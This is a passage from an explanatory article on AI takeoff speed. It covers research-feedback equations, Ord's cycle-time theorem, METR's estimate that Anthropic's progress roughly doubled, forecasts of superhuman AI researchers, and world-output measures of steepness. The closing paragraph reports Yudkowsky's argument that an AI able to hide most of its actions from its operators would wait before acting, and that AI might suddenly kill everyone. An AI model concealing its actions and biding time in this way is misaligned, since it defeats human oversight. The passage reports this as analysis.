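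Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The median takeoff took 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. The median was below five years partly because some runs made AGI easy to train, which rules out a large gap. Some runs also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already doing much of the research by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. The median was 4.3 years when takeoff was instead counted from the point at which AI could do 20% of AI research tasks.

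These figures cover the period before AGI. Davidson's best guess was that the step from AGI to superintelligence, which is where Ruth and Colin disagree, would take less than a year. AGI would multiply the effort going into algorithms more than tenfold, and the algorithms' efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

### The feedback equation

Davidson made a rough calculation, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, of how large this effort could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers take two years to double algorithmic efficiency, which is 40,000 years of individual work, and that the same improvement is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so it takes 4 million years of work. A developer that had just spent four months training AGI on 10<sup>32</sup> operations could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same hardware. Dividing 4 million years of work among 100 million copies gives a doubling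 in about two weeks, though Davidson put it at about a month.

The division assumes that 100 million researchers get 100 million times as much done as one. It also covers only one doubling, and the next may be harder. Economists have a standard equation for research that allows for both problems, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because β is positive, the growth rate of A falls as A rises if the number of human researchers is fixed.

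Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, does, gives

dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ−β</sup>

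Each doubling of efficiency adds enough labour to make research 2<sup>λ</sup> times as fast, but it also makes the next improvement 2<sup>β</sup> times as hard. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up. If they are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down but doesn't stop.

Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year when AI takes over the research. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain then takes for three values of the exponent 1 + λ − β.

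| Exponent | First tenfold gain | Last tenfold gain | Whole thousandfold gain | Yearly growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 6.7 years | 13.6 years | 1.3-fold |
| 1.0 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 3-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years | 3.4 years | 79-fold |

The takeoff starts on the same date in every row, so someone who knew that date exactly could still be wrong about the takeoff's length by a factor of four. The rows are also hard to tell apart early on, because after the first tenfold gain they differ by only a year, which measurement noise can easily hide.

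Economists estimate λ and β from past research, usually as the ratio λ ÷ β. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total past research doubles, and growth speeds up if it is above 1. (It differs from the exponent in the table. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 but the exponent is 1.1.) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates, with central values of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. These estimates lean towards acceleration, but they come from periods when people did the research.

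A measures efficiency, and greater efficiency gives a company more AI researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. The equation could therefore underestimate how steep takeoff will be, since AI could also work on making its successors cleverer. But Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current methods good at everything, because they work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

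### The time each cycle takes

With an exponent of 1.2, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after 4.6 years. Few people who use such models expect this to happen; they expect growth to follow the curve for a while and then run into some limit. Ord objects that the curve may be wrong well before then, because in the equation, every improvement speeds up research instantly. In practice, somebody has to design the next system, train it and put it to work before it can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

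Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- the cycle times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total
- the gains ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … add up to infinity.

If the cycle times add up to a finite total, infinitely many cycles fit in before some date, and because the gains add up without limit, A passes every level by then. If the total is infinite, only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date, and since each adds a finite gain, A is still finite on that date.

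Suppose the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the cycles together take two years. If each cycle adds one unit to A, then A passes every finite level within two years, even though the gains never get larger. If the gains start at one unit and also halve each cycle, A never rises by more than two units and there is no vertical asymptote.

The cycle times also have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If they are 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they approach zero but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. In Ord's example, A is multiplied by 2<sup>A</sup> in every cycle and soon becomes too large to write out, but it never reaches infinity.

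Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new generation of chipmaking equipment takes decades. The fastest loops also cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. The anonymous reviewer of Davidson's report had made the same point about deployment, arguing that growth can't become infinite if there is always some minimum delay before companies can use a new system.

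The delay also slows a thousandfold gain in efficiency. If the exponent is again 1.2 but AI's improvements affect the pace of research only once every six months, the gain takes 5.5 years instead of 3.4. After 4.5 years, just before the original equation reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about 270-fold. This is still much faster than with an exponent of 1 and the same six-month cycles, where a thousandfold gain takes eight years. The growth rate also keeps rising, which puts this case in Ord's middle category of growth that eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote.

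Ord argues that this category, which earlier models mostly overlooked, should be the default expectation for explosive growth. One plausible path begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI shortens research cycles, and settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as the remaining improvements run out. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that growth was hyperbolic, because a rate that kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never become infinite.

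A takeoff could still be fast and dangerous. If AI permanently made research ten times faster, the progress curve would keep its shape, but the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Efficiency and capability

The feedback equation counts AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

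Tadepalli's model splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. A software-only takeoff, with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can't exceed

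human-only output ÷ (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

however much AI labour there is. The elasticity σ (sigma) is how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about six times human-only output when AI can do half the tasks, and over 300 times when it can do 90%. (Davidson's cubic limit on the gains from automation is the same formula with σ at two-thirds.)

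If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. With 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 2,000 more, it can never do more than 3,000 researchers' worth of work, even if AI could do every task. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers it can run.

Tadepalli divides the growth in each kind of progress by the growth in the research effort that produced it, and both ratios have to be above 1. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough.

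Tadepalli estimated the capability ratio at 3.45 using METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credited 46% of that growth to better algorithms. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. That is a lot to infer from 96 software and research tasks, but the conclusion that efficiency is weaker than capability doesn't depend much on it. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the capability ratio further.

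When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence and the data are poor. The growth rates, for example, come from different periods.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is badly measured. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest estimate is low because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and most of the historical gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. This raises doubts about a takeoff on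 fixed hardware, where training runs could not keep growing.

The model could underestimate a takeoff for two reasons. It assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. And if AI became better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would treat this only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

### Whether scarce compute for experiments stops the loop

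AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, in addition to the computing power they need to run. Astral Codex Ten describes the sceptical view that the first few thousand AI researchers would do all the work that doesn't require waiting for a long training run, leaving the other millions with nothing useful to do. If so, the feedback equation fails, because doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware adds nothing once they are all waiting for results.

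How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might choose experiments more carefully, for example, or predict some of the results. Suppose computing power for experiments starts out as 30% of the value of everything that goes into research, and a company then gets unlimited AI labour but no more chips for experiments. The standard formula for combining two inputs gives these limits, where σ is now how easily labour can replace experiments:

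| σ | Most that research output can grow |
|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | no growth |
| 1/3 | 1.8-fold |
| 2/3 | 11-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

For any σ below 1, the acceleration eventually ends and growth slows, because research output approaches its limit while ideas keep getting harder to find. When σ is exactly 1, there is no limit, but doubling labour alone still raises output by less than it would if experiments grew too, so λ has to exceed β by a wider margin.

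Nobody has a reliable value for σ. Tadepalli reports that estimates in a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ranged from no replacement to easy replacement, which covers every row of the table. Davidson included computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck on software research. For hardware research, which needs physical equipment, Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment could speed up progress about 100-fold. Tadepalli's own model leaves out experiments, so its near-even split is not evidence for or against this objection.

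One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a company can train a test model with a tenth of the computation, it can run ten times as many tests on the same chips. This works only if small tests show how an idea would perform in the company's largest models. If the idea has to be tested at full size, and a full-size run always occupies the same chips for the same number of weeks, better algorithms improve the models but don't let the company run tests more often.

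Astral Codex Ten replied differently after trying the interactive version of Davidson's model. Making bottlenecks severe enough to remove the explosion seemed to require values that don't match what economists observe elsewhere. The blog conceded that 100 million AI researchers without bodies would be an unusual workforce, so the past may be a poor guide. The model's "conservative" settings also removed the explosion, even with normal values for bottlenecks and duplicated effort.

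In a research note for METR (2026), two economists who had just written a paper on AI's contribution to AI research listed several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including the need for experiments, a shortage of data, and a shortage of computing power for training or running models. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were most uncertain about how much AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms as it becomes more capable.

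The objection is stronger against an endless acceleration than against a short, steep one. With σ at two-thirds, the loop has a limit, but research output can grow as much as 11-fold before reaching it. A limit that high would allow something like Ruth's six months, whereas a limit of 1.8-fold would make Colin's fifteen years easier to believe.

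## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

To use the feedback equation, a forecaster needs to know how much AI contributes to AI research today. METR estimated this for one company, Anthropic, in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

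The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw these models' scores but neither requested nor received access to the models. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. Most of the team agreed with it, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

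### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

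Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

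The ratio depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15. If Anthropic's true earlier pace was 20, the same recent progress is a speed-up of only 1.45. One reason to suspect a faster earlier pace is that METR's estimate of the ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

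Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

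### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

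For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need much of this to separate AI's contribution from other factors. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

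It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

After METR published its findings, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, suggested a rival explanation, that Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 for the same reason OpenAI's had in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, since they weren't good enough in 2024.

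This account fits the public scores well and would explain why adding other developers shrinks METR's estimate, but it can't explain evidence that only METR saw. METR also allows for part of this account, because it thinks other factors mattered most in late 2025. The two accounts differ mainly on what has kept the pace high since then.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates this labour uplift, which is like coding uplift but covers all of a researcher's work. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

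Cotra starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra growth has to come from algorithms. If compute used to supply a third of the growth and algorithms two-thirds, doubling the total requires algorithms to contribute five-thirds of the old total, 2.5 times as much as before. If each used to supply half, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that progress on METR's index corresponds to growth in effective compute.

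The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This range assumes that labour and computing power have equal weights, with an exponent of 0.5 each. If labour's exponent were 0.6, the range would be about 3 to 6, and at 0.4 it would be about 6 to 16.

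Ideas also get harder to find as the easy improvements are used up. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so keeping up a doubled pace takes more labour every month. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power was enough to offset this and keep the old pace. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift is now perhaps 10. The estimate assumes that AI has been driving the faster pace for long enough to use up many of the easy improvements, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

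The table applies the first two steps to other values of the overall speed-up due to AI. The ranges assume that compute previously accounted for a third to a half of progress.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.1–2.4 times | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 |

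An error in the overall pace grows at each step of the calculation, so METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 2 to 25 for labour uplift, even if AI caused the whole speed-up and the rest of the calculation is right.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. That would increase output more than giving every researcher nine colleagues, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done as one. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

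Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12 in October, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The polls also asked about people's own work, which can speed up a lot even if they still have to wait for training runs.

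METR's central estimate, if right, is evidence about how much scarce computing power limits research. When labour is a poor substitute for experiments (an elasticity of 1/3 in the earlier example), even unlimited labour can make research only 1.8 times as productive. Algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast would exceed that limit, unless researchers had also found ways to run experiments that need less computing power. If the overall pace were only 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up would stay below that limit, so a sceptic about fast takeoffs could accept the low end of METR's range without changing their mind.

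### How one estimate moved both the date and the steepness

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues first estimated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's figures imply about the same. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 on the index to a baseline of 1 gives 1.72, and treating the causes as multiplying gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74.

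Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Applying Cotra's steps in reverse shows roughly why. Kokotajlo had estimated a coding uplift of 2 in August, growing fast enough to reach about 2.5 by November. Even if all research labour were sped up as much as coding, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. So either the uplift was much larger than Kokotajlo thought, or each unit of uplift helped more than these formulas imply. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but reached no strong conclusions.

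The forecasts concern two milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather have its AI researchers without any humans than the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the SAR soonest, put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. In November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

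They used several methods to forecast the SAR:

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
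| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. Their dates are early because the current pace is high, or because uplift and automation have grown quickly, so the group's start date doesn't depend entirely on a runaway feedback loop.

The last method does include the loop. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing assumptions, ran it many times and threw out every run that didn't reach METR's figure. Few runs reached it, so the February date comes from unusual combinations of inputs. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because it ruled out many runs in which AI's contribution was growing even faster. The filter has kept the wrong runs if the true figure for November is 1.3.

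METR's estimate affects steepness because the same faster research continues after the SAR. Suppose the SAR is three years of progress away at the old pace, and superintelligence is another three years of progress beyond that. (These distances are only for illustration.)

| What happens to the pace from now on | Time to the SAR | SAR to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the old pace | 36 months | 36 months |
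| It stays at twice the old pace | 18 months | 18 months |
| It starts at twice the old pace and doubles with every two further years' worth of progress | 11 months | 4 months |

In the first row, the past year's extra progress has brought the date forward by a year but hasn't made the takeoff steeper. A lasting doubling of the pace halves both intervals. If the pace keeps rising, the second interval shrinks more than the first, because AI has improved further by then. The index can't yet show which row is right, because a year of doubled progress is consistent with all three. Results from later models would be needed to distinguish between them.

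### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up from AI in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

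The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are in some tension, but both can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of useful work that only keeps progress at its old pace. The company might also have changed its view after October, or it might use AI less effectively than Anthropic does. Evidently, AI can write most of a company's code without doubling the company's progress.

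The data from OpenAI show a much larger acceleration, but on a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at about four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

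That ratio may be large mostly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and released the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once. An OpenAI executive had described the model from around March 2026, where the curve bends, in much the same way. If this is right, the steep part of the curve is partly catch-up and should flatten. Ord has also raised the possibility that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

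The capability indexes of Epoch and METR also show no bend at the same point. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to solve a problem, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves. It adds that the balance between the two has changed over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

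The loss data therefore add little to the estimate of how much AI is helping. They do show that a company can suddenly improve one part of its training much faster than it had been recently, which is a reason not to treat past trends as an upper limit.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

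A tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with the 26% figure if that 26% is all AI contributes. In Davidson's formulas, automating 26% of research tasks makes research between 1.35 and 2.5 times as productive. For a much larger uplift, AI would also have to greatly speed up the other 74% of the work. That could be happening, since a person can lead a project while AI writes all the code for it, so the share of work Claude leads is a poor measure of uplift.

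Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects to reading the trend as a path to an intelligence explosion. He argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task that anyone could write down. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and have sped up only moderately. The highest level on Anthropic's automation scale was still at 0%.

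METR's finding is a partial answer to this objection, because METR measured the models that the research produced, regardless of what share of the tasks AI did. The prediction about what happens next could still be right. If people still do a small but essential part of the work, research could double in speed now but reach a limit before it becomes ten times faster.

### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

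Cotra argues that it is natural to expect AI to speed up researchers more as it improves, and that naively extrapolating this leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. OpenAI's models, however, improved at a roughly constant rate after their progress sped up in 2024. If Anthropic's models are following the same pattern, the second row of the table above is a better guide than the third.

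The part of research that AI speeds up most may also stop being the part that matters most. In November, the AI researcher Ron Bodkin built a version of the AI Futures Project's model that separates two kinds of research judgement. As ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, explains, a research idea passes through three stages:

- Researchers test ideas in small experiments and pick the best result.
- They try it at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. The surviving share is called transfer.
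- The full-scale result improves a measured score, which may or may not make the model more useful in the real world. How far it does is called validity.

Suppose an idea improves a small model by 10%, transfer is 60% and validity is 50%. The real gain is then 3%. If AI raises transfer to 100% by predicting which ideas will scale, the real gain rises to 5%. It can go higher only if validity or the small-scale gain also improves.

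AI can learn to improve transfer by practice, because a company finds out whether an idea works at scale every time it tries one. Validity is much harder to learn, because someone has to notice when a model scores well without being any better, and the real test may be months of use by customers. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research judgement improves by 3 standard deviations for every year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin kept that rate for transfer but used 0.5 standard deviations for validity.

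If both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, Bodkin's model predicts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. If one kind, validity, improves at the slower rate, the model predicts TED-AI 20 months later, in February 2029, even though it still includes compounding gains from AI research.

Bodkin did not measure the slower rate, which is a judgement about how hard validity is to learn. METR's estimate doesn't test it either, because an index of well-specified tasks mostly measures skills that AI can practise against a score. Two forecasters could agree that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast on those tasks and still give dates for TED-AI that are 20 months apart.

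## Steepness measured by the growth of world output

Forecasters can measure steepness by the growth of world output, the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. In a 2018 essay quoted in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, Christiano predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. By Christiano's definition, that would be a slow takeoff, whereas takeoff would be fast if output doubled in a single year first.

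World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, let alone one. The Bank of Canada (2026) projects that the world's potential output, meaning what economies can produce without overheating, will grow by about 3.1% a year until 2029, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

The four-year doubling of world output has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because output normally also doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling.

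### How sharp a rise still counts as slow

Suppose the growth rate itself rises by a constant factor x every year. If growth is the change in the logarithm of output, the growth over the four years before any moment is proportional to 1 − x<sup>−4</sup>, and the growth over the following year is proportional to x − 1. Takeoff is slow if the first is larger:

1 − x<sup>−4</sup> > x − 1

This holds until x reaches about 1.93. The table gives three examples, with times counted from when growth starts to rise above 3.1%.

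| Yearly factor x | First four-year doubling ends | First one-year doubling begins | Time from 5% to 20% growth | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | after 11.4 years | after 16.6 years | 7.2 years | slow |
| 1.5 | after 6.0 years | after 7.2 years | 3.3 years | slow |
| 3 | too late to count | after 2.3 years | 1.2 years | fast |

A takeoff can be "slow" even if the growth rate of world output nearly doubles every year. If the growth rate started at today's level and was multiplied by 1.9 each year, world output would complete its first one-year doubling in a little over five years.

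Davidson also measures steepness by the number of years world output growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. World growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and last averaged more than 5% over five years in 1974, so he treats 5% as a sign that something unusual is happening. He excludes growth that is recovery from a war or disaster. At 20%, he expects people to be struggling to keep up. This measure is easier to understand than Christiano's test, but its two end points are fairly arbitrary.

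Christiano's definition can classify people in surprising ways. If Ruth thinks output will double during 2029, soon after her date for superintelligence, she is almost certainly predicting a fast takeoff, because a slow one would require output to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling first. Mina, who accepts Ruth's dates but expects little economic change until about 2038, could still be predicting a slow takeoff if she expects growth to build up gradually after that. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that an AI sector growing very fast from a small base can make a takeoff fast by this definition even when AI improves gradually.

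### Whether growth speeds up before very powerful AI arrives

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. Developers want their systems to be useful, so that AI should already be having a very large effect on the economy. Investors would also have a reason to fund it. If it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because the earlier AI would earn profits in the meantime.

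Companies are slow to adopt today's AI, but Christiano expects them to adopt very powerful AI quickly, and to take an intermediate time to adopt the AI that comes in between. Growth would then pass through something like 30% a year on the way to higher rates. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this view some historical support, finding that large sudden jumps in a technology's performance appear to be rare.

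In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage, and then the two debated it directly. He accepted that very powerful AI would have precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much impact. He compared such precursors to a nuclear reactor in which each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average. The reaction there dies out, while in an almost identical reactor with an average of 1.001 it keeps growing. He also said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

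Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI's progress from showing up in the growth figures. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval still takes months. And an AI that could hide most, but not all, of its actions from its operators would have a reason to wait. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of explosive growth beforehand.

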